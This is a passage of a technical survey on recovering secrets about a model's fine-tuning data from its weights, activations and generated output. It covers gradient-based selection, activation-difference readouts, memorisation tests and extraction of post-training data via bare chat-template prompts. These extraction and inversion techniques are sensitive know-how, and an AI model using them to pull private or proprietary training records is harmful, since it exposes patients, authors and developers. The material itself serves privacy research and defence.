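Each document in a training set pushes the model's weights in a particular direction. Anyone with the base model can compute that push for any document, as a gradient, without training anything. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use this to look for substitutes for a secret fine-tuning set. (This is the same Morris who measured how much models memorise.)

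Their method, SELECT, gives a document $x$ a high score if it would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

$$\text{score}(x) = -\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights, $\theta_f$ for the fine-tuned model's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but training lowers a loss by moving against its gradient.)

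In principle, an attacker could search for the best-scoring text imaginable. But words don't allow the small adjustments that such a search needs, and to check a candidate dataset properly the attacker would have to train a model on it. SELECT therefore writes nothing and only chooses among existing documents:

1. Collect a pool of public text. In the main experiments this was 10,000 Wikipedia passages.
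2. If the target is a classifier, have it label every passage.
3. Compute each passage's gradient, using only the model's last layer, and compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the scores.
4. Pick passages one at a time. Each new pick is the one that brings the total push of the chosen set closest to the actual change in the weights. Stop at 1,000.

A passage's gradient changes during training, and the attacker has no copies of the model from partway through. Morris and colleagues create substitutes by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions, then average the scores across them.

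Step 4 makes a large difference. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning raised both by the same amount. Two football reports each push the weights by (4, 0), and a business report pushes them by (0, 3). The two football reports have the highest scores, but their combined push is (8, 0), which is 45 degrees off the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. One football report and the business report together push by (4, 3), which is only 8 degrees off.

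The paper's printed objective doesn't capture this, because it adds up a separate score for each document in the set. The best set would then be the top scorers, and picking documents one at a time would produce the same set. But in the experiments, taking the top scorers gave far worse results than SELECT, so the code presumably compares the direction of the total, as the paper's description of the method suggests.

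### How good the substitutes are

To test a selected set, Morris and colleagues trained a new model on it and measured how well that model performed the target's task. The targets were copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on 10,000 records from one dataset. AG News contains news stories labeled with one of four topics, DBPedia contains factual articles labeled with one of 14 categories, and IMDB contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. They also fine-tuned two Llama models on ordinary web text, for which they measured perplexity (lower is better).

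| Target | Random text | Lowest-perplexity text | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 66% | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40% | 53% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55% | 54% | 64% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The best of the three classification results is on AG News, where a model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages came within 8 points of one trained on the real news stories. The Llama-3.2-3B result is also strong, but for Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the most predictable text worked almost as well as SELECT, so the change in weights added almost nothing.

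The "random" column is not a no-target baseline. The target had labelled those passages too, so 66% on AG News is roughly what an attacker could achieve with black-box access, by asking the target to label Wikipedia. The weights account for the gain from 66% to 80%. (All the columns benefit from something that a real attacker wouldn't have, a set of correctly labelled examples for deciding when to stop training.)

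Morris and colleagues suggest that DBPedia and IMDB were harder because they have more classes, but IMDB has only two. A more likely cause for IMDB is the pool of public text, since SELECT can only choose passages from that pool and Wikipedia contains few that read like film reviews. In a separate test, accuracy on IMDB was 65% with passages from Wikipedia, 68% with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 76% with other IMDB reviews.

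Several other conditions mattered less. SELECT beat random selection on AG News even when the gradients were compressed to 512 numbers. It also worked when the attacker and the developer used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. Across all nine combinations of three common optimisers, perplexity stayed between 2.0 and 2.7, while random selection gave at least 3.4. With only 100 passages, however, SELECT did no better than random selection.

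### A similar model from dissimilar text

Morris and colleagues used two measures of how closely the selected passages resemble the secret data. Vocabulary overlap is the share of tokens that the two sets have in common. Embedding distance compares meanings. It represents each text as a vector and measures how far, on average, the vectors of one set would have to move to match those of the other.

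On AG News, vocabulary overlap was 82% for random passages and 85% for SELECT's, while embedding distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT's. To show what a perfect recovery would look like, the researchers gradually replaced the selected passages with true records, and the distance fell to about 0.69. If that figure applies to AG News, SELECT closed almost two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between random text and the true data, but only about a tenth of the gap in embedding distance.

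For Llama-3.2-3B, random text and SELECT's text scored almost the same on both measures. Overlap was 85.1% for random text and 85.0% for SELECT's, and the distances were 1.331 and 1.329. The researchers say this is because the pool was already very similar to the true data.

The conclusion that SELECT recovers "essential information" about the fine-tuning data is therefore hard to accept, at least if that means what the data look like. The method finds text that teaches a model the same task. A competitor who wants to copy a product could find that useful, and the developer might well object. But someone trying to learn what a hospital's patients talk about would learn little from 1,000 Wikipedia passages that move the weights toward those of the fine-tuned model.

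Morris and colleagues also tested pools that included the true records, which made up between 10% and about 90% of the pool. As that share rose, the selected set came closer to the original data and trained a better model. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate leaked records this way. However, a random selection would also contain more true records as their share rose, so the trend alone doesn't show that SELECT can tell them apart from the rest. Comparing the number of true records it picked with the number expected by chance would settle the question.

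### Reading the average shift in activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a model's activations, rather than its weights, before and after fine-tuning. It finds that fine-tuning on one subject changes how the model processes text on unrelated subjects, and that this change makes the fine-tuning subject easy to identify.

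A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds an activation for every token, a list of thousands of numbers. An *activation difference* is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same text. It depends partly on the text, so Minder and colleagues average it over 10,000 unrelated web texts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

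Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in the model's middle layer, and $j$ runs over the first five tokens of each text. Effects that depend on the particular text largely cancel, leaving what fine-tuning adds regardless of the input.

Minder and colleagues turn the resulting list of numbers into language in two ways, and call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

They use Patchscope to read the average activation difference as single words. They give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats each item after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They then replace the activation at the question mark with the average difference, scaled up or down. The model continues the pattern by repeating whatever word the new activation represents. Words from the prompt can also appear in the answer, so they use three prompts and keep only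 the tokens that rank highly for all of them.

To get whole sentences, the method steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations at every token as it writes. This exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. The multiple is the largest at which the text is still coherent.

One of their test models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. On ordinary web text, its average difference translated into "stocks", "these", "options", "investments", "high" and "should". When the researchers then steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big." Neither the web text nor the request was about money, so the subject can only have come from the fine-tuned model.

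Another model, a small version of Google's Gemma, had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its activation difference decoded to "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When steered with that difference, the model answered the same request with the heading of a cake-baking method.

### What an agent could work out from the traces

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of the models on synthetic documents that asserted a false fact, usually 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Six came from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Six played a game in which the model hints at a secret word, and the last had learned a preference for cats.

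A language model graded the 20 tokens that Patchscope ranked highest for each model. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of them were relevant to the fine-tuning data. These figures somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they come from whichever of the five positions gave the best result, and an attacker wouldn't know which to choose. The grader used for the main results was also the most lenient of the three tested. But all three graders found far more relevant tokens in the activation difference than in either model's ordinary activations.

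To test whether the relevant tokens could be interpreted, Minder and colleagues gave them, along with some steered text, to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuned model had learned. The agent received no hint about possible subjects. In some runs it could also send up to five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A baseline agent had no activation results but could send up to 50 prompts. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. For the models fine-tuned on false facts, an answer that named only the general subject scored 2, and a higher score required specific facts, such as the recommended oven temperature in the training documents.

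They repeated the test with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model. The table shows the share of models for which each agent reached a given score.

| Agent | GPT-5: 2 or more | GPT-5: 4 or more | GPT-5 Chat: 2 or more | GPT-5 Chat: 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |
| Activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| Activation results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |

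With GPT-5, activation results made the agent more than twice as good at finding the broad aim and about 30 times as good at finding details. The larger ratio is fragile because the baseline is only 1%, and with GPT-5 Chat the same ratio is 10. The absolute figures are a better guide. Even with activation results, the agent running on GPT-5 missed most of the details for 70% of the models.

A no-target baseline would be close to zero, because nobody who knew only that a model was a version of Gemma would guess a subject like false facts about baking. The 50-prompt agent does have access to the target, so comparing against it shows what the activations add to a short conversation, but not what they add to the thousands of generated texts that an attacker would collect to estimate a proportion.

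The attacker doesn't need the exact model the developer started from. In the main tests, the researchers compared each fine-tuned chat model with the chat model before fine-tuning. For some of the false-fact models, they also used the base model from before chat training. The differences then included everything chat training had changed, but the agent did about as well.

### Cats in a list of numbers

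The cat-loving model shows a limit of this approach. Its fine-tuning data contained only sequences of numbers generated by another cat-loving model. Training on those numbers transferred the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning.

Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model, and the agent concluded that the developers had fine-tuned it on content about cats and pets. The grader awarded full marks because the task was to find out what the model had learned. But the answer was wrong about the training data, and someone using the method for model inversion would have reported a nonexistent collection of texts about cats.

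In the other 32 cases, what the model learned had the same subject as the training data, as we would expect in most real fine-tuning. But the activation difference is direct evidence only of what changed in the model.

### Why the trace appears in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 fine-tuning documents are about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake words more likely in every context. Limiting this change to documents about baking would not lower the loss further, because the fine-tuning data contains no documents about anything else.

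They tested the explanation by removing the trace and watching what happened to the loss. As the fine-tuned model runs, they replace the part of its activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde{h}_j = P\,h^{\text{base}}_j + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects an activation onto $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. If the trace reflects overfitting, this change should make the model worse on its fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text.

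With a Qwen model and a Llama model, the loss on fine-tuning documents rose and the loss on ordinary text fell. With a Gemma model, both losses rose, though the loss on ordinary text rose only slightly. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far fine-tuning had moved Gemma from its base model, since replacing its activations along other directions did similar harm. Two clear cases out of three support the proposed explanation but don't prove it, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying mechanism is still unclear.

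The explanation also fits the way shared pushes add up during training, since the subject is what all 40,000 documents have in common.

### Mixing in other text

If the model overfits because all the fine-tuning documents have something in common, adding documents on other subjects should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages from C4.

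Adding even 4,000 pages weakened the trace considerably, and in a small Llama model it reduced the trace to the level of the comparison tests. With 40,000 added pages, the agent's average score was no higher than 2 in any setting. With 80,000, steered text was no longer much closer to the fine-tuning documents than normal output was, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for the Qwen model.

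The remedy can weaken what the developer wanted the model to learn. It weakened the false beliefs in the Llama model that lost its trace so quickly, and weakened them much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. The researchers also tried blocking, during fine-tuning, the directions that reveal its subject, but a substantial trace remained in all three models they tested.

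Mixing in other data makes the trace hard to read but doesn't fully remove it. In the models with 80,000 added pages, removing the direction of the average difference still did about half as much damage on the fine-tuning documents as in the unmixed models. When the researchers added ordinary chat data to the training of the models that gave bad advice, the agent still did better with activation results than with 50 prompts.

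An auditor should therefore not take a missing trace as evidence that the data were harmless. The mixed models had trained on all 40,000 false documents, and most still treated much of the documents' content as true.

The hospital could easily add 1,000 web pages to its 10,000 dialogues, but this would protect only a minor secret. The trace would probably consist of medical words, and people already know that a hospital's chatbot learned from medical text. The hospital is more likely to want to hide the share of its patients who have HIV. Minder and colleagues didn't try to estimate proportions or test whether mixing hides them. If an attacker prompted the chatbot to write like a patient, it would presumably generate much the same mix of patients as before, since few web pages resemble a consultation.

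### Broadly fine-tuned models

All 33 models were *model organisms*, models trained to have a known peculiarity so that researchers can study it. Commercial chat models are trained on far more varied data, including conversations about code, cooking and tax. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning on such data should leave little trace of a subject in the weights and activations, because the conversations have hardly any subject in common.

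Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three published models and found no clear trace of the chat data, except possibly in a small Qwen model. For that model, the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant. They were phrases such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", which might come from the chat data or might mean nothing. The test could have missed something, because the real chat data are secret and the researchers used a public chat dataset instead. Even so, the results differ sharply from those for the cake models.

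Three more models fell between these extremes. Other researchers had made them by fine-tuning an image-reading Qwen model on instructions about medical images, pictures of food or satellite photographs. Each model's training examples shared one subject but varied much more than the false documents did. Patchscope revealed almost nothing about the subject, and steering revealed a faint trace of it.

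An agent with only the activation results still described these models better than an agent that could send 50 prompts. It did worse when it could also ask five questions of its own. It often named the right subject at first and then got sidetracked, for example by describing imaginary pictures to the models and asking them to repeat the descriptions. A much simpler method was to ask a model to describe "this image" without attaching one. The base model usually pointed out that there was no image, while the fine-tuned model often described the kind of picture it had trained on.

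The method works best on models fine-tuned on the most uniform data. It reveals least about the pairs outsiders are most curious about, such as Llama 3 and its chat version. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a single product's manuals is much more exposed to it than Meta is.

### Asking Claude to read the weights

A more capable model might find traces that these methods miss. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could examine the weights of small networks and identify what sort of data they had been trained on. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated their experiments in November with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

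In an experiment on the language of the training text, Kundu trained three small models to predict text one character at a time. One learned from Python code, one from English Wikipedia and one from Japanese literature spelled in Latin letters. He then removed the layers that convert characters into numbers and back, which left about 7 million weights from the middle of each model and nothing to show which character was which. Claude had no base model to compare these weights with, so it had less information than an attacker who has both a base model and its fine-tuned version.

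Claude could analyse the weights in a Python session but could not run the network. Claude received no list of possible answers, and Kundu withheld the number of characters each model knew because that number differed between the three models. He wrote the grading rules before the first run and ran the test five times per model.

Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so it scored 5 out of 15, getting only the English model right. Someone could have got the same score by guessing English every time, without looking at the weights. Claude's stated confidence was low, at 0.3 to 0.4.

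Kundu's controls help narrow down what went wrong. Claude could interpret the weights, since in all 15 runs it found the part of the network that copies repeated patterns, which Kundu had located by running the full models. He also checked the transcripts and confirmed that Claude hadn't cheated by running the network. In his tests on other small networks, Claude recognised all ten untrained ones, so it doesn't invent a subject for every set of numbers.

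Claude estimated from the weights that the Python model handled about 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others 26 to 38. Code uses far more symbols than prose, so a cut-off at 50 would have identified the Python model. Claude instead argued that the pattern was "too gradual for source code" and settled on English. It never considered Japanese in Latin letters.

The same thing happened with image generators. Kundu gave Claude the weights of three that drew circles, squares or triangles, and in 11 of 21 runs Claude answered that they drew handwritten digits, which small image models are very often trained on. Kundu concludes that Claude reads structure well but falls back on its prior expectations when asked about training data. This is a clear case of the no-target baseline problem, because a guess based on what such models usually learn can be mistaken for a reading of the weights.

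Claude did much better at choosing between two fine-tuned models. Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models on the same questions, each including an answer suggested by the user. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer, and the other learned to agree with the user. Claude identified the agreeable model from the weights alone in all six runs, two for each pair. The two runs on a pair gave nearly identical answers, so this is closer to three successes out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The task was also easier because Claude had only two possible answers to choose from and had a copy of the layer that links numbers to words.

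Takehi and colleagues had reported a much better result on language. According to Kundu, GPT-6 Astra named the correct language in six out of six attempts, two for each of three similar models. Giving the same answer every time could not have produced that score across three languages, so unless the prompts gave the answers away, the weights did reveal what kind of text the models had learned from. The two studies used different networks and different readers, and the scores alone don't show which of these explains the better result.

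## When generated text comes close to training records

A model's output sometimes contains some of its training data word for word. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, some of them rare or sensitive, using only black-box access. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), later researchers found that models memorise more when they are larger and when a text appears more often in training.

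More recent work also covers output that is close but not identical to a training record. The model may have memorized the record, or it may have generated similar text from patterns common to such records.

### Copies and good guesses

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the exact tokens that follow. A good model can sometimes do this for text it has never seen, because some continuations are easy to predict.

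Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus. They did the same with 5,000 passages from entries dated after the corpus ends, which the model should not have been able to memorise.

| Exact continuation | Training passages | False-positive rate, set by newer passages |
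|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens could be good guessing, but almost none of it could be at 50 tokens. The model completed only one of the newer passages, and that passage turned out to contain text from the training data.

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They score a passage $s$ by the probability that the model gives its ending, score $N$ newer passages $W_i$ in the same way, and compute

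$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s) \,\}}{N + 1}$$

If a passage ranks first against 999 newer ones, $\hat{p}$ is 0.001. A passage the model had never seen would rank first only once in 1,000 times, provided the newer passages resemble it in every way except age.

Exact matching can also miss copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The probability of the exact continuation was 14%, but it rose to 36% when they added just two versions with small differences. On Wikipedia, allowing small differences raised the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. (Both figures exceed the 0.74% in the table because they count any passage with at least a 0.1% chance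 of appearing, even if it isn't the model's first choice.)

Rates for famous books are far higher. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a stretch of 50 tokens as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the newer book, excluding that book's quotations from older works. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

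Most of that text would never appear in practice. Some of the memorised stretches have a probability of about $10^{-21}$. At a thousand queries a second, producing one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per stretch, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and also appears within a realistic number of attempts.

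### A dispute over what counts

Liu and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard. To measure how much of a book a model has memorised, they count every matching run of five or more words. Their prompts summarise the plot of the target passage, so a short match could come from the summary. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) objects that nobody can tell how many matches are false without running the same procedure on books outside the training data.

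Other researchers, including Morris and colleagues, argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation in general, because models can complete word for word text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies did not remove near-duplicates of the training data from their supposedly unseen text. If a model trained on one copy of a famous speech completes a slightly different copy, it has still memorised the speech.

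They do agree that output alone proves little. They found a short prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and another that made it produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model's training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but finding a prompt that produces it doesn't show that it did.

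### Why extracted text is a poor sample

Extraction most readily recovers text that is repeated in the training data, while matched comparisons work best on distinctive text. A model may have memorised "take one tablet with food" from a particular dialogue, but a matched comparison can't confirm this, because the model would predict the phrase just as easily in a dialogue it had never seen.

Extracted records can therefore give a very distorted picture of the training data. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 dialogues consist mostly of the same leaflet about diabetes. If an attacker recovers half of these and 1% of the rest, they get 250 leaflet dialogues and 95 others. The leaflet dialogues would make up 72% of the extracted records but only 5% of the training data.

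Huang and colleagues point to this bias to explain why extracted samples are a bad basis for property inference.

### Letting the model write the user's message

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. A chatbot's software normally puts these markers around whatever the user types. Someone who runs an open model controls the whole input, so they can supply the opening of the template without a message, and the model then writes the message itself.

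In 2024, Xu and colleagues used this to build Magpie, a method that makes new fine-tuning data from existing chat models. They suspected that some of the output was the models' own training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). They use "alignment data" to mean any data that a developer collects to improve particular abilities, including mathematics as well as safety. They reasoned that because the markers appear only in post-training, a model should associate them with the data from that stage.

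They needed a model with public post-training data and chose OLMo 2 13B, whose fine-tuning set contains 939,344 pairs of questions and answers. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model only the opening of the chat template and let it write. Repeat this up to a million times.
2. Convert every generated text and every fine-tuning sample into a vector with gemini-embedding-001, a Google model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
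3. For each generated text, find the fine-tuning sample with the most similar vector.
4. Count the generated text as memorised if the similarity is at least 0.95.

If $e(A)$ is the vector for text $A$, scaled to length 1, the *embedding similarity* of two texts is

$$s_{\text{emb}}(A, B) = e(A) \cdot e(B)$$

For comparison, Barbero and colleagues also matched 100,000 generated texts by their spelling. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and the string similarity is

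$$s_{\text{str}}(A, B) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(A, B)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Here they required a score of at least 0.9, a cut-off that Google had used for its Gemini 2.5 models.

### One sum, two scores

One text generated by OLMo 2 contains a multiple-choice question on the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with five options. The closest training sample contains the same question, and both texts give the correct answer, 5184, as option E. The four wrong options all differ between the texts, and so do the phrases that introduce the solution. The embedding similarity is 0.986, but the string similarity is only 0.699, so the generated text would not count as memorised by string similarity.

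The details suggest that the model memorized the solution from its training data. The generated solution and the training record have the same formatting damage, with exponents run into the numbers (so $6^4$ appears as "64") and denominators left on a separate line. The generated version also gets one denominator wrong, so the fraction as written would not equal 5184. A model that was working out the sum would be unlikely to reproduce the damage or to reach the right answer from the wrong fraction.

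String matching missed many cases like this and found almost no memorised texts, while embedding similarity found many more. Barbero and colleagues conclude that string matching undercounts by a factor of at least ten. The conference summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* makes the stronger claim that models leak at least ten times more training data "than previously believed".

The factor of ten depends on two cut-offs on unrelated scales, one of which Barbero and colleagues chose by reading examples. The paper shows how the scores are distributed but does not state either rate. Its published examples give a better idea of what a given embedding score means:

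| Embedding similarity | Generated text | Closest training sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A loan at 12% that costs 5,400 rupees in interest over three years | The same loan, with answer options and working |
| 0.97 | Round a list of numbers to powers of two | The same task with a different list |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister |
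| 0.90 | A student rents a car for a week | A photographer rents a car for six days and scratches it |
| 0.85 | The number of days a class has for a project | The hours a professor needs to review projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical "September Song" comes from | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |

The loan example shows why embedding similarity is useful. The generated question is nearly identical to the one in the training sample, down to the figures, but its string similarity to the whole sample is only 0.43 because the sample is much longer. Embedding similarity can also mislead, since the two lists of numbers have the same embedding score as the loan example but share only the instructions.

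Even unrelated texts score high on this scale. The average best match for texts generated from the template was 0.892, close to the score of the two car rentals. With only the start-of-text marker as a prompt, the average was 0.857. The template therefore steers the model towards its fine-tuning data, but the model typically produces a text on a similar subject rather than a copy.

### Questions that reinforcement learning left behind

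Barbero and colleagues repeated the procedure with Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics questions. Among 100,000 generated texts, they found some of the training questions word for word. One was to find the quotient of $3z^4 - 4z^3 + 5z^2 - 11z + 2$ and $2 + 3z$, which is so specific that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and never directly trains it to produce the questions. The identifiers that Tan and colleagues planted left no trace under reinforcement learning, but the model had to produce those itself as answers, whereas here it was given each question in full.

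Barbero and colleagues suggest that training on an answer $A$ can make its question $Q$ more likely by accident. If a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the probability of the answer, then the question's probability changes by approximately

$$\log P(Q; \theta') - \log P(Q; \theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q; \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q; \theta)$$

The question may become more likely whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, though this is speculation. The same could happen in ordinary fine-tuning on replies only, but Huang and colleagues found that a model learned little from such training about how many of the patients were women.

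The model might also have seen these public questions during pretraining. To separate the effects of the two stages, Barbero and colleagues compared the questions' probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. Many rose, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning had an effect, but the researchers did not make the same comparison for similar questions outside the training set. Part of the rise could come from the model learning to expect mathematics questions in general.

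### Training a new model on the output

If generated texts resemble the fine-tuning data closely enough, a competitor could fine-tune on them instead. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated texts and compared the result with a copy fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on generated texts scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on three of eight benchmarks and within a point of the other model on another three. It scored 4 points lower on a test of harder mathematics and 16 points lower on a test of instruction following.

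They also extracted 57,000 mathematics questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning. A new model trained on those questions did about as well as the original model on four mathematics benchmarks.

These results show that the output is useful, which is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. Models also learned much of a target's task from the Wikipedia passages that SELECT chose, though those passages didn't look like the target's data. Barbero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the generated texts, so some of their quality may come from Gemini. The fine-tuning results also omit the base model's scores, which would show how much room there was for either dataset to improve it.

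### One record or a narrow genre

The question about Emily's height has the same wording as the training sample, but with a different height and a brother in place of a sister. OLMo 2 may have memorized that sample imperfectly, or it may have learned the pattern from dozens of similar questions and filled in new details. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reproduce samples that occurred in many versions or had related samples in its earlier training data, which fits both explanations.

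Held-out samples could help to separate them. Before fine-tuning, a developer would randomly divide its data into two equal halves, $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{held}}$, and train only on the first. For each generated text $g$, it would then find the best match in each half:

$$M(g, D) = \max_{x \in D} s_{\text{emb}}(g, x)$$

If 20% of the generated texts had a match scoring at least 0.95 in the training half and 18% had one in the held-out half, most of the matches would be due to the genre. Only the extra 2 percentage points would be evidence that the model remembered records. The halves must be the same size, because a larger set offers more chances of a close match.

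Barbero and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Their only baseline started generation from the start-of-text marker alone. This shows what the template adds, but the model had trained on the same samples in both cases.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had OLMo 2 7B generate questions and answers about safety, then compared them with the model's original safety data using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The generated questions scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for questions and 0.244 for answers. The output therefore resembled the original data more than the public datasets did. But other people had written those datasets in their own styles, and MAUVE compares whole collections, so the model could have got these scores by learning the style and topics of its safety data without remembering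 any record.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which also uses embedding similarity, cautions that a high score alone can't distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity. A proper control can also increase the number of memorised examples detected. In *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), a study of image generators, a fixed similarity cut-off identified 39 of 61 memorised images, while comparing each image's best score with those of matched controls identified about 46.

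Even held-out samples would be hard to use as a comparison when the data is as repetitive as OLMo 2's. If one half contained a question with Emily at 55 inches and the other contained the same question with Emily at 56, a generated version with Emily at 54 would match both. Cooper and colleagues would not count the held-out question as unseen text, because they require that nothing in the training data comes within the chosen tolerance of it. At a tolerance of 0.95, this rule would remove most of the repetitive questions from the held-out half and leave mostly unusual ones, which would not be a fair comparison.

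The researchers could instead check the details that vary within a genre. The generated loan problem has the same interest rate, term and amount as the training sample, which suggests that the model memorised that problem or a copy of it. The generated text about Emily gets her height and sibling wrong, so it is much weaker evidence. Comparing how often such details match the training sample with how often they match a held-out sample would measure memorisation better than the average similarity does.

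### Patients, authors and developers

Whether generated text exposes a patient depends on which details it reproduces. Suppose a hospital's chatbot writes a dialogue with an embedding similarity of 0.97 to a real one. If the dialogue includes the patient's real name and diagnosis, it exposes the patient. If it has the same complaint and advice but an invented name, it reveals what the hospital's consultations are like but nothing about that patient. Barbero and colleagues accept that close string matching suits cases such as credit card numbers. It also suits names, because the exact details matter there too.

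Copyright generally protects an author's wording and not a genre, so a near-exact match would also be more useful to an author than a high embedding score. The 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that an attacker could realistically extract is therefore more relevant to a copyright claim than a model's ability to write thrillers in the same style. Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5% of the book, which might be relevant to an argument that the weights themselves hold a copy, but that figure is a poor guide to what users will see. Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now often cite extraction research, sometimes for claims that go beyond the evidence.

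Either explanation gives a developer guarding a trade secret reason to worry, because a competitor doesn't need the original question about Emily if the model will generate thousands of similar ones in roughly the original proportions. The relevant comparison is between these generated questions and the public data the competitor could have used anyway.

In one such comparison, Fang and colleagues added safety data when fine-tuning a chat model for a new task, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training. They then measured how often the model gave harmful responses.

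| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% |
| The developer's original data | 0.60% | not available |
| Generated, unprocessed | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Generated, filtered and with unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50% | 0.58% |

For Llama 3, nearly all of the improvement came from rewriting the unsafe answers, so we can infer little from it about what the model had leaked. For OLMo 2, the unprocessed output worked about as well as the developer's own data, while both public datasets made the model less safe than adding no data. However, each model was trained on its own output, whereas a competitor would have to use that output to train a different model.

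## Defences and what they protect

The hospital might want to hide one patient's dialogue, the typical content of a class such as "psychiatry", or a fact about all 10,000 dialogues, such as a proportion. Differential privacy, the best-known defence, provides a proven guarantee only for the single dialogue. Protecting classes and proportions requires other methods, most of which have no proven guarantee.

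### Hiding one record

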